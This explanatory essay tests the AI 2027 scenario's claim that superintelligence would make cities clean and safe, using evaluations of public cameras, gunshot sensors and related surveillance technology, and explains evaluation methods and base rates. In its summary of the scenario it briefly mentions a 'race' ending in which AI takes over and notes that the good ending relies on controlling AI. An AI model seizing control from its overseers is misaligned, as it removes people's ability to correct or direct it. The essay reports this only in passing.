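# Forecasts of AI's social benefits, tested against the record of surveillance technology

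## What do the forecasts promise, and how can past technology test them?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern what machines will be able to do. Some also describe how people will live afterwards, such as whether the streets will be safe, whether government will work well and whether anyone will still be poor. The boldest of these depend on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

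No one can yet check predictions about life after superintelligence, but more modest promises about earlier technology can be checked. For decades, cities have bought technology in the hope of becoming safer and better run, including public cameras, microphones that detect gunfire, number plate readers, face recognition, software that predicts where crimes will happen, and the sensor networks and data platforms of "smart city" programmes. Researchers have evaluated many of these systems, and their results can show how often a new technical ability made life better for residents. This is the nearest thing to a test of the bolder forecasts, though superintelligence may be too different from these systems for the comparison to settle much.

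### Clean and safe cities by 2029

The forecast tested here is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It is a scenario forecast, a dated story of how AI development could unfold, which the team offers as a plausible prediction. The story starts in mid-2025 and runs month by month into the future. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The forecast reached a large audience. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read it.

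The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, gives up a few months of its lead to rebuild its AI on a design whose reasoning humans can read. This works, and the company ends up with AI that does what its makers intend. Superintelligence then arrives in April 2028. Under the heading "2029", "Cities become clean and safe", and poverty disappears even in developing countries, thanks to foreign aid and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). A few paragraphs later, the story mentions that the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system "which some would call dystopian", though it is competently run and "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime".

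AI 2027 says far more about how this change happens than about the cities. In its story, copies of the AI work inside government by October 2028, where they manage mass job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and help the US drug regulator approve new treatments at record speed. Robots come from converted car plants. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so the paper estimates that a buyer who converted a tenth of the factories might get 100,000 robots a month. In the story, output of all kinds of new robot is projected to reach a million a month by mid-2028. Both the United States and China open special economic zones where this industry can grow "without the usual red tape". In an appendix, economic growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, within a few years. The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty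 years, so it would then double about every eight months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain how this makes a street safer. Robots could pick up litter, a basic income could remove some of the motives for theft, and the surveillance system could catch or deter offenders. But they make none of these connections, give no crime rate and do not define "safe". In their timeline, most of the new robots of May 2028 go to factories and building sites, and the Pentagon gets priority for the rest, so the cities would have to improve quickly after that.

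It is unclear how quickly the change would happen. The period from April 2028 to some point in 2029 is nine to twenty months, but the text just before the 2029 heading reads "Over the next few years, the world changes dramatically", which could extend the change into the early 2030s. A fair test should allow several years.

*AI 2027* also hedges its forecasts, more than critics sometimes acknowledge. The introduction says that "much of this is guesswork." The website calls the story "one of many possible futures" and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, though it says the goal is predictive accuracy. The forecasters regard the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and think AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they depict. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for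 human-level AI at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They compare forecasting robot production to asking the inventors of the steam engine about modern car factories. They also think the slowdown ending depends on optimistic assumptions about controlling AI, a good deal of luck, and the right people winning power struggles.

The claim is that if people build a superintelligence and it does what they want, cities will become clean and safe within a few years. It is a passing remark in a story about other things, but it deserves attention because it leaves out how a more capable machine would make streets safer, as sellers of police technology have done for a long time.

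### What the forecasters have published since

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo leads, released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), describes how the US and Chinese governments could agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the same text the team summarizes its earlier work as a prediction of extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, without mentioning safe cities.

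The team does not expect governments to take its advice. In an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July 2026 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Axios listed obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. *AI 2040* forecasts what would follow if governments took the advice, so its optimistic passages are not predictions of what will happen under current conditions.

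Those passages are still useful because their claim about government closely resembles the one in *AI 2027*. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, described them in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his description, voters, politicians and journalists consult AI advisers with a strong forecasting record, which "breathes new life into our usually sclerotic political system". With billions of AIs at the level of human geniuses available, "Various social ills get ended." He calls this a "pleasant fantasy" and points out that the story assumes an America that makes only good decisions.

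Kokotajlo is more careful on this point than the 2025 scenario was. Asked what life would be like in the mid-2030s of Plan A, when only 8% of Americans have jobs, he told Rodriguez and Cox that material needs would be more than met, but that the social side is hard to predict. He said social change would be much slower than the machines because humans still think at their usual pace, but AI assistants would help them go faster, so he expects a pace in between. If he is right, there is reason to treat "fusion power" and "safe cities" as different sorts of prediction, even when they appear in the same paragraph.

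Outside this group, dated forecasts about crime are rarer. *AI's Impact by 2040*, a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, includes one in its expert essays on life in 2040. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, imagines that by 2040 a basic income will have reduced crime. The centre dates his essay to November 2023, well before *AI 2027*. Glenn's claim is weaker than the one about clean and safe cities because it begins with "Ideally", but it does name a cause. Other forecasts include percentages, such as the one the consultancy McKinsey made for smart-city technology in 2018.

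### Capability gain, output and outcome

Arguments about technology and safety often go wrong because people use "works" to mean three different things. A gunshot sensor system illustrates the difference. It has microphones on rooftops and lamp posts, and software calculates where a loud bang came from using the slight differences in when the sound reaches each microphone.

A *capability gain* means that a system can do a technical task better than before. Here the task is detecting and locating gunfire, and the gain is large if residents seldom phone the police about shots. An *output* is what an agency does with the system, such as alerting a dispatcher, getting a patrol car there sooner, or making an arrest. An *outcome* is a change in people's lives that the system was meant to bring about, such as fewer shootings or fewer deaths among those who are shot. An arrest counts as an output,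 even though it feels like success and officials often present it that way, because a city can make more arrests without anyone being safer.

Some invented numbers show how much can leak away between the two ends. Take a city with 1,000 incidents of gunfire a year. Residents report 300 of them. With sensors the police learn of 900, three times as many. Suppose that officers responding to the 600 extra incidents catch an armed suspect 2% of the time, which makes 12 arrests, and that each arrest prevents three later incidents. That comes to 36 fewer incidents, a fall of 3.6%. The detection figures would look superb in a sales brochure and a resident would notice nothing. (The sum ignores deterrence: if people expected the police to turn up every time, some might not shoot at all. Whether they do expect it is a question for evidence.)

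The 2025 scenario describes capability gains in detail, outputs such as robots built and jobs replaced in fair detail, and outcomes very briefly.

### Why a before-and-after comparison proves little

Suppose a neighbourhood had 100 shootings in the year before it installed sensors and 80 in the year after. The mayor announces a 20% fall. Several things other than the sensors could have caused that fall.

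If crime falls after a city buys a surveillance system, it may have been falling everywhere, or the city may have hired more officers or opened a youth programme in the same year. Cities also tend to buy such systems after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whatever anyone does (regression to the mean). The comparison can also make a system look worse than it is. If the police start to learn of gunfire that no one used to report, recorded gunfire rises while actual gunfire stays the same.

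Chance can also change the number of shootings from year to year. If shootings happened independently of one another, a place that averages 100 a year would have a standard deviation of about 10 in its yearly count and about 14 in the difference between two years, so a drop of 20 would not be unusual. Real shootings come in clusters because one leads to another, which makes the yearly count vary even more.

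The mayor needs to know how many shootings there would have been without the sensors. Nobody can observe that number, so evaluators estimate it. The main methods differ in where the estimate comes from.

In a randomised trial, evaluators choose half the places on a list at random, install the system there and leave the rest alone. Because only luck separates the groups, other influences such as the economy, the weather or police hiring should affect both about equally, and any difference larger than luck would explain can be attributed to the system. The method needs many places, so a city that puts one sensor network over one district cannot use it. Results can also mislead when effects spill over. If a camera makes offenders move a street away, it has displaced the crime rather than prevented it, and if that street is in the comparison group, the camera will look more effective than it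 is.

A quasi-experiment compares places that have the system with similar places that don't, instead of assigning the system by a random draw. In the example, evaluators might find neighbourhoods without sensors that have the same income, density and history of shootings, and see their count go from 100 to 85. The count fell by 20 in the sensor neighbourhood and by 15 in the others, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 5. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the system, which no one can fully test. Evaluators usually check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. This helps, but it would not reveal a problem if, for example, a mayor chose the sensor district because a gang had just moved in.

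When a whole city adopts a system and no single city resembles it closely enough for comparison, evaluators can use the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from several cities. They give each untreated city a weight, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average follows the treated city's crime as closely as possible in the years before adoption. For example, if the treated city had 200 shootings a year, the best match might be half of city A (240 a year), three tenths of city B (160) and a fifth of city C (160), which also makes 200. If A has 210 shootings after adoption, B has 150 and C has 130, the synthetic city has 105 + 45 + 26 = 176. If the treated city has 170, the estimated effect is 6 fewer shootings, or about 3%, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of 30 fewer.

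To judge whether a gap of 6 could be due to chance, evaluators repeat the procedure on each untreated city as though it had adopted the system. If many of those cities also show gaps of 6 or more, the treated city's gap is not evidence of an effect. A shock that hits only the treated city after adoption can still look like an effect of the system, because no weighting of the other cities can account for it.

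All of these methods can miss a real effect. Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size, is often low for rare events like shootings. If a system truly cuts shootings by 10%, evaluators comparing places with and without it need about 1,500 shootings in the comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting the cut at the usual standard of significance. Even that figure rests on the generous assumption that shootings are independent events. Most single neighbourhoods would take over a decade to record that many. A study that finds no significant effect may therefore mean that the system is useless, or only that the study was too small. Readers can use the margin of error to distinguish the two. A range from −2% to +2% suggests the system has little or no effect, while a range from −30% to +30% is too wide to show whether it works.

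### From a record to a probability

A forecaster can use a collection of evaluations as a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help predict its result. The *base rate* is how often a result occurred in that set. If evaluators had tested 40 systems and 10 had improved an outcome, the base rate of success would be 25%. For surveillance and smart-city technology, the relevant figure is the conversion rate, the share of evaluated systems whose capability gain was followed by a measured improvement in an outcome.

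Choosing the reference class takes judgement, and two honest people can choose differently. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a very good version of police software will look at police software, while someone who thinks of it as a general change in what societies can do might prefer electricity or clean water, which did a great deal for cities. The base rate also depends on which systems were evaluated and which results were published. Vendors have little reason to commission a study they expect their product to fail, and academics find it easier to publish a striking result than a dull one.

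*Calibration* means adjusting forecasts so that stated probabilities match how often events happen and predicted effect sizes match the actual ones. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. If improvements usually turn out half as large as a forecaster predicted, the forecaster should halve the next prediction.

To its credit, the AI Futures Project checks its own forecasts this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, at which a year in the scenario takes sixteen months in reality. The Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, put the range at 70 to 90%. Events have sped up since then. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues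 (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now accelerating AI research at a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. If nobody deliberately slows the work, they expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs.

The scenario has held up well on capability, but the same exercise found that it did less well on people and institutions. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters said their biggest error was about the public's attention to AI, at least by the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026. Two misses are a small sample, and both concern the response to AI rather than its benefits, but they are still a reason to grade predictions about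 capability separately from predictions about people and institutions. The Project's forecasts of AI milestones now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out government action to slow it.

Nobody can check the sentence about cities in the same way until a superintelligence exists. A forecaster can start from a base rate and adjust it for whatever makes the new case different. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A base rate of 25% is odds of one to three. If the special features of the new case are three times as likely to appear in a success as in a failure, the odds are multiplied by three and become one to one, or 50%. If they are thirty times as likely, the odds become ten to one, or about 91%. People who agree on the past cases, and therefore on the base rate, can still reach very different probabilities because they disagree about the multiplier.

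## Did public cameras reduce crime?

Researchers have been testing whether public cameras cut crime for about forty years, which makes cameras a good first case for the reference class. Most of these studies call the cameras closed-circuit television (CCTV), because the pictures go to a control room instead of being broadcast. Cities adopted them quickly. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, cite a US survey in which 49% of local police departments used CCTV, as did 87% of those serving at least 250,000 people. They also mention an early complaint from British criminologists that officials bought cameras because the idea sounded plausible and let them be seen doing something about crime.

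Public cameras let one operator watch dozens of streets and replay what happened on them the night before. Nobody disputes this large gain in capability, but it does not necessarily mean that crime falls.

### How a camera could prevent a crime

Public cameras are meant to reduce crime mainly by deterrence. A thief notices the camera, thinks the risk of getting caught has gone up, and leaves the car alone. This doesn't require anyone to watch the screen, and a dummy camera would work as well as a real one as long as the thief didn't know it was fake. A camera can also help the police catch someone in the act, if an operator is watching the right screen and an officer is close enough to arrive in time. The recording may help detectives identify a suspect later, but that prevents crime only if the arrest keeps the offender off the streets or deters other people.

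Cameras could also backfire. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023) point out in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* that people who feel protected may become careless, and that cameras, like gunshot sensors, can increase recorded crime even when actual crime does not rise.

Researchers know little about which of these effects matter. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a research summary for British police, lists seven ways in which cameras might reduce crime but says that the reviews behind it tested none of them. Interviews with prisoners give some reason to doubt that cameras simply deter offenders. In one British study, most offenders did not see cameras as a serious threat and worried more about the police turning up. Offenders who had been caught or convicted with the help of footage took cameras more seriously.

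### What 76 evaluations found

The 2019 review by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas is still the main summary of the evidence. It updates a series that began with Welsh and Farrington (2002), who set the rules for which studies to count. Cameras had to be the main thing that changed. Evaluators had to have counted crimes before and after, both in the camera area and in at least one comparable area without cameras, which excludes every simple before-and-after study. Each area also needed at least 20 crimes in the earlier period. The first version of the 2019 review, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018), collected 80 studies for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention. The team could pool results from 76 of them, including 34 from the UK and 24 from the US. Evaluators followed crime for an average of 17 months after the cameras went up, and some stopped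 after two months.

For each study, the reviewers compared the change in crime in the camera area with the change in the comparison area. Suppose a camera area had 400 recorded crimes in the year before installation and 300 in the year after, while the comparison area went from 500 to 430. Crime fell by 25% in the camera area, to 75% of its old level, and to 86% in the comparison area. Dividing 0.75 by 0.86 gives 0.87, so the camera area had 13% less crime than if it had followed the comparison area. Reviewers usually invert this ratio, which here gives 1.15, and call it the relative effect size. A value above 1 means the camera area did better than the comparison area.

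Piza and colleagues averaged the 76 ratios, giving more weight to the more precise studies, and found crime about 13% lower in places with cameras. The table shows that figure and several breakdowns. The ranges are based on ratios reproduced by Gaffney and colleagues, converted as in the example.

| Cameras and crimes compared | Evaluations | Crime relative to comparison areas | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
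| All evaluations | 76 | 13% lower | 7% to 18% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower | 5% to 58% lower |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower | 1% to 35% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower | 2% to 25% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower | 2% to 24% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | 5% lower | 5% higher to 14% lower |
| Operators watch live | 54 | 15% lower | 7% to 21% lower |
| No live watching | up to 22 | 2% lower | 5% higher to 7% lower |
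| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 34% lower | 18% to 47% lower |
| Cameras with one other measure | 26 | 7% lower | 2% higher to 15% lower |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 8% lower | 1% higher to 15% lower |

These percentages are less exact than they look. Gaffney and colleagues put the same overall result through a different formula and get 10%.

The result for violence matters most for a forecast of safe cities, because people fear violence more than theft from cars. The estimate, based on 29 evaluations, is precise enough to rule out a large average effect but not a small one. Cameras may also lead to more violence being recorded, which could hide some real reduction, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they make violent places peaceful.

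Cameras alone probably reduce crime a little. The review's estimate is an 8% fall, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, where the cut-off is 0.05). Most summaries correctly report that the effect was not significant, but this is easy to misread as no effect. The evidence is clearer that places combining cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting, fencing and warning signs, did much better, because the two ranges in the table do not overlap.

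The difference in results between watched and unwatched cameras is harder to interpret. In every British evaluation that described its monitoring, operators watched live, and British schemes had better results in general, with crime about 21% lower. Live watching may well help, but comparing watched with unwatched cameras is partly comparing Britain with other countries, and these numbers cannot separate the effect of watching from other differences between the countries.

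Results varied a lot by place. Crime was 12% lower in residential areas, across 16 studies. The largest group, 33 studies of town and city centres, showed no significant effect overall, with seven studies reporting falls in crime and three reporting rises. Results for public housing and public transport were mostly not significant, though four transport studies are too few to show much. According to Gaffney and colleagues, about 86% of the variation between all the studies is beyond what chance would produce, so the average does not describe any particular city very well.

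The College of Policing rates the review's evidence of an overall reduction "very strong". Gaffney and colleagues, using a standard checklist for reviews, rate it "low", mainly because Piza and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in each study or provide a table describing them. Both judgements are reasonable. The search was thorough and the rules were sensible, but most of the underlying studies compare places chosen for cameras with places that were not. According to *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024), from the Swedish research institute SNS, rising crime in the chosen places can hide a real benefit, and adding officers or street lights at the same time makes it impossible to isolate the cameras' effect.

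Displacement was less of a problem than many critics expected. Of the 50 studies that also looked at neighbouring areas, six reported evidence that crime had moved there.

### Why car parks did best

Cameras can be expected to work well in car parks. The area is small enough for a few cameras to cover most of it, and a car thief has to drive the stolen car out through an exit, where a camera can record it. A separate evaluation of 13 English schemes found that crime fell more where the cameras covered more of the area. A thief choosing between two car parks also has more time to consider the risk than someone throwing a punch outside a bar usually does.

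But the operators of these car parks rarely installed cameras alone. The Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024) reports that all six car-park schemes in the earlier review by Welsh and Farrington also had guards, lighting or fencing. Those measures could account for much of the 37% fall in crime. The figure is close to the 34% fall for cameras combined with several other measures, and some of the same studies probably produced both. The 37% therefore does not show how much the cameras themselves added, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

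*Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities* (La Vigne and Lowry, 2011) describes a randomised trial of cameras in car parks in Washington, DC. Roughly half of the serious crime on the transit system's property took place in its parking facilities. The Urban Institute researchers, working with the transit police, matched 50 pairs of facilities by size, type, local crime rate and other features. The police put cameras at the exits of one facility in each pair, chosen at random, with signs warning drivers that their number plates were being recorded. After a year, the researchers found no effect on car crime or on crime in general.

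The trial tested little besides deterrence, and the cameras, as installed, did not deter crime. To save money, the police put one live camera and two dummies at each site, and the live ones took still pictures of departing cars. La Vigne and Lowry also report that the police did not use the pictures in investigations or to plan patrols, and that nobody could view them from a central room.

Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* covers only seven randomised trials and natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided which places got cameras. Crime fell by 24 to 28% in streets and urban subway stations but did not fall in car parks, nearly the reverse of the ranking in the large review. Seven studies are few, and the car-park result depends heavily on the Washington trial. Even so, the evidence for car parks, CCTV's best-known success, looks much weaker once the effects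 of fences and guards are excluded.

### Newark over eleven years

Newark, New Jersey, a city of about 280,000 people with a long history of violence, began installing police cameras in 2007 and ended up with 146. Criminologists have studied them often enough to see how a result holds up under repeated checks.

Caplan, Kennedy and Petrossian published the first evaluation in 2011. They mapped the area visible from each of the first 73 cameras, which they called its viewshed, and compared crime there with crime in the viewsheds of 73 imaginary cameras at random locations, for 13 months before and after installation. Car theft fell significantly in the real viewsheds, but not significantly more than in the imaginary ones, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations. Shootings and thefts from cars showed no significant difference either. Piza then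 compared more than a hundred camera viewsheds with places matched for earlier crime, arrests and the make-up of the local population. This time car theft did fall significantly in the year after installation, but thefts from cars and violent crime did not. Based on these two studies, CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective".

Part of the explanation is that two operators watched all the cameras. They reported about 27 incidents a week in the system's first 19 weeks, but only about two a week after it had grown to 146 cameras. Detections fell because the city had added cameras without adding people to watch them. Later systems try to get round this limit by using software, including face recognition, to watch the pictures. Operators also told researchers that they often did not bother to report what they saw, because their reports joined the same queue as emergency calls and the suspects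 would be gone by the time a car arrived. British operators similarly complained that in some schemes, when they saw a crime happening, they could only dial 999 like anyone else.

In the summer of 2011, Piza, Caplan and colleagues tried to fix both problems at once. As they describe in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (2014), they sorted 38 groups of cameras into 19 pairs and randomly chose one group from each pair. For four hours a night, four nights a week, over 11 weeks, an extra operator watched only the chosen cameras and radioed two unmarked patrol cars that had no other work. The operator reported 74 incidents, and officers took action 64 times, including 39 arrests. In the same weeks of the previous year, those cameras had led to four reports.

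During these hours, calls to the police about violence fell from 40 to 25 in the chosen areas and rose from 21 to 34 in the others. After adjusting for earlier crime and the size of the areas, the researchers estimated a 48% reduction. They found no sign that violence had moved to neighboring areas.

This is the most encouraging result in Newark, but it rests on a few dozen calls. The researchers calculated that their tests had between a 15% and a 53% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. When power is that low, results that reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, because only unusually large estimates are significant. The real reduction was therefore probably smaller than 48%, though it may have been substantial. It also did not last. In the 11 weeks after the extra staff left, violence over the whole week was almost the same in both groups. Oddly, 55 of the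 74 reports concerned drugs, yet calls about drugs did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that interrupting dealers may have prevented the fights that go with the drug trade without stopping the trade.

In *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) followed up on the cameras over 11 years. They used a form of synthetic control that builds the comparison from many small areas instead of a few cities. Car theft was significantly lower only in the third and fourth years. The reduction in the first two years fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), and in the long run it faded. There were also hints that robbery moved nearby in the first two years (p = 0.09) and that theft from cars did so in years nine to eleven (p = 0.06).

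Piza and colleagues interpret this as deterrence that built up slowly and then decayed, and they warn that short evaluations can miss both. Testing several crimes over several periods could also produce such a result by chance. If the cameras did nothing, nine independent tests would still give at least one significant result about 37% of the time. But car theft also fell in the earlier Newark studies, so I would not attribute the pattern to chance alone. A small, real effect, limited to car theft and to a few years, best fits the whole Newark record.

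### Do cameras help the police solve crimes?

Police often defend cameras as a tool for investigation, whatever their effect on the crime rate. The relevant measure is the clearance rate, the share of cases that police solve, usually by an arrest. Clearance is an output of police work, but a higher rate could reduce crime if more arrests deter more offenders.

Jung and Wheeler, in *The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates*, examined 329 cameras that the Dallas police installed and monitored between 2014 and 2017. They compared cases near each camera before and after installation and checked how the change varied with distance. The clearance rate rose by about two percentage points close to a camera, but the gain shrank with distance and disappeared within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). That pattern makes it less likely that the rise came from police getting better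 at solving cases across the whole city.

Nearly all of the extra clearances were for thefts. More than 15,000 thefts took place near the cameras after installation, and the model estimates that the cameras led to fewer than 300 extra clearances, or less than one per camera. Wheeler concludes in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published* that no reasonable cost-benefit analysis could justify the Dallas cameras by the cases they helped to solve. This conclusion does not account for any crime the cameras deterred, which the study did not set out to measure.

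### Cameras outside Britain and the United States

Some of the more favourable results come from elsewhere, including Medellín, Colombia, which installed cameras in a nearly random order, giving researchers something like an experiment. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) found that both crimes and arrests fell where the cameras were installed, with no sign that crime had moved to other areas. The city had not hired more people to watch the screens, and prosecutors could not use the footage, which leaves deterrence as the only explanation. It worked there without the live monitoring that seemed so important in the 2019 review, perhaps because offenders did not yet know how little the cameras raised their risk of punishment.

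*Police monitored cameras and crime*, by Munyo and Rossi, found that police-monitored cameras introduced in Montevideo, Uruguay, in 2013 reduced crime by about 20%. An evaluation of cameras in the Stockholm subway found a reduction of about 25%. The Probable Causation blog post *Cameras are good* cites both figures to argue that careful studies favour cameras. Such studies deserve more weight than ordinary comparisons of neighbourhoods, but the post leaves out less favourable ones, such as the Washington trial. In Taipei, police monitored nearly 12,000 new cameras, one of the larger programmes evaluated, and the effects on property crime and robbery were mixed, according to the summary in *Micro Places*, CEBCP's database of policing research.

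China has gone furthest with cameras. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large evaluation of the country's programme, covers cities from 2014 to 2019. Because cities with more crime may buy more cameras, the economists relied on the fact that cities which already had camera manufacturers installed more of them. This method isolates the effect of cameras only if the manufacturers affect crime in no other way. On that assumption, crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime committed in public view. The economists estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373, which they call highly cost-effective. English schemes gave a low return on average, partly because their biggest effect was on car theft, a relatively low-cost crime.

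The study's weak point is its assumption about factories, since a city with an electronics industry may also be richer or growing faster, and either could lower crime by itself. But the study measures whole cities with dense camera networks, while most of the Western evaluations measure a few streets with a handful of cameras. If cameras deter mainly when an offender cannot find a street without one, the Western studies would miss most of the benefit. This is the best reason in the camera literature to think that a much larger system might reduce crime more than the results from small ones suggest.

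Ma and colleagues also found that denser surveillance was associated with a greater sense of security and more satisfaction with the government. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, found that public spending on cameras made locals in Chinese cities feel safer, but made migrants feel safer only if they had social ties in the city.

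## Did gunshot sensors, plate readers and face recognition do better than cameras?

Most street cameras depend on someone watching a screen, and Newark's two operators could not keep up with 146 cameras. Gunshot sensors, number plate readers and face recognition remove that limit because their software runs all day and alerts the police only when it detects a gunshot, a stolen car or a wanted person. If cameras disappointed mainly because nobody had time to watch them, these systems should have done better.

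### How microphones locate a shot

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, dominates the market for gunshot sensors. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, counts about 170 cities that use it. A covered area has roughly 20 microphones per square mile. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the gun was about 170 metres closer to the first. The points that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the shot came from where the two cross.

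Software then judges whether the noise was gunfire, and SoundThinking's staff listen to the recording. The police usually have a location within a minute of the shot. The company puts the margin of error at 80 feet (24 metres). The system is unreliable for shots fired indoors, from silenced weapons or from guns of .25 calibre or smaller.

Gunshot sensors detect far more gunfire than residents report. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) cites research from Washington, DC, and Oakland in which residents called 911 about only 12% of the gunfire that sensors detected. Sensors are also faster when somebody does call. *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, an article in Vital City by the criminologist Eric Piza, reports that alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first call. In more than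 a quarter of cases, the caller and the sensors placed the shot on streets that did not cross.

The accuracy of gunshot alerts is harder to measure. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%), ruled one out in 47, and could not tell in the other 771. Revolvers don't eject shell casings, so police may find nothing on the ground even when an alert is correct. SoundThinking's 97% accuracy figure counts only the errors that its customers notice and report.

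### What changed in Chicago and Kansas City

Both cities installed ShotSpotter in 2012, and Piza's team studied them in what it believes is the largest research project on the technology. Kansas City's system covered 3.5 square miles and never expanded. The researchers compared that area with a synthetic control built from street segments elsewhere in the city.

Chicago first installed gunshot sensors across about three square miles, then added ten more phases between February 2017 and May 2018, until the sensors covered 136 square miles, about 60% of the city. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared police districts that had sensors with similar districts that did not have them yet, using monthly counts for every district from 2008 to 2019. It averaged the results over all eleven phases.

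The table follows the results from the alert to the victim.

| Step | Kansas City | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' time over the last 500 metres to reported gunfire | 267 seconds after an alert, 391 after a 911 call | 139 seconds after an alert, 149 after a 911 call |
| Ballistic evidence collected | 30% more | no estimate |
| Guns recovered | 11% more, just short of significance | 11% more |
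| 911 calls about shots fired | 22% fewer | no significant change |
| People shot, fatally or not | no significant change | no significant change |
| Share of shootings solved | no significant change | no significant change |

Police in both cities reached reported gunfire faster, stopped closer to it and collected more evidence. But the number of people shot did not measurably fall, and police solved no more of the shootings. The sensors may not have caused the rise in recovered guns in Chicago, because the police opened support centres, where analysts watch cameras and alerts together, in many of the same districts at about the same time.

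The fall in shots-fired calls in Kansas City is the only result that could mean less gunfire, but residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to report the shots. Sensor data can't show which happened, because nobody has a count of gunfire from before the sensors were installed. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2024), in *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri*, conclude that a police department wanting fewer unauthorised gunshots might consider the system, while one wanting fewer victims should consider spending the money elsewhere. An earlier study of St. Louis found the same pattern, with about 30% fewer calls and no change in violent crime.

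These studies could easily have missed a real benefit in Kansas City, where the margin of error for fatal shootings runs from a 23% fall to a 30% rise. Chicago is much bigger, and VerBruggen treats its estimates as some of the most precise available, but the figures in the Chicago paper do not fit together well. Connealy and colleagues equate 37 extra non-fatal shootings with a 3.4% rise, which implies about 1,070 such shootings in the covered districts, yet they count 11,034 there between 2017 and 2019 alone. Their main estimates show slightly more people shot, which does not suggest a benefit, but it is unclear how small a benefit those estimates can rule out.

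The project's final report to the Justice Department found about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more non-fatal ones in parts of Chicago covered by the sensors than in matched streets elsewhere. The sensors are unlikely to have caused the difference. Chicago first installed them in the districts with the most gun violence, after a surge in 2016, and shootings in the comparison streets may have been following a different trend.

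### Why better detection did not mean fewer victims

Chicago's own records explain much of the gap. Between January and late September 2024 the sensors produced more than 33,000 alerts, and in about three quarters of those cases nobody called 911. Officers gave first aid to a gunshot victim after only 160 alerts, and in 152 of those someone had also called 911. About 400 of the 500 guns that police recovered after alerts, and 400 of the 500 arrests, also came from incidents that a resident had reported. The sensors mostly added knowledge of gunfire that hit nobody and left little to find, and more accurate microphones would not change that.

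A randomised trial in Philadelphia of another company's system had similar results. Researchers randomly chose 17 of 34 street-camera sites and added a gunshot sensor to each. Over eight months, police responses to gunshot reports near those sites rose by 259%, but the number of confirmed shootings did not change significantly.

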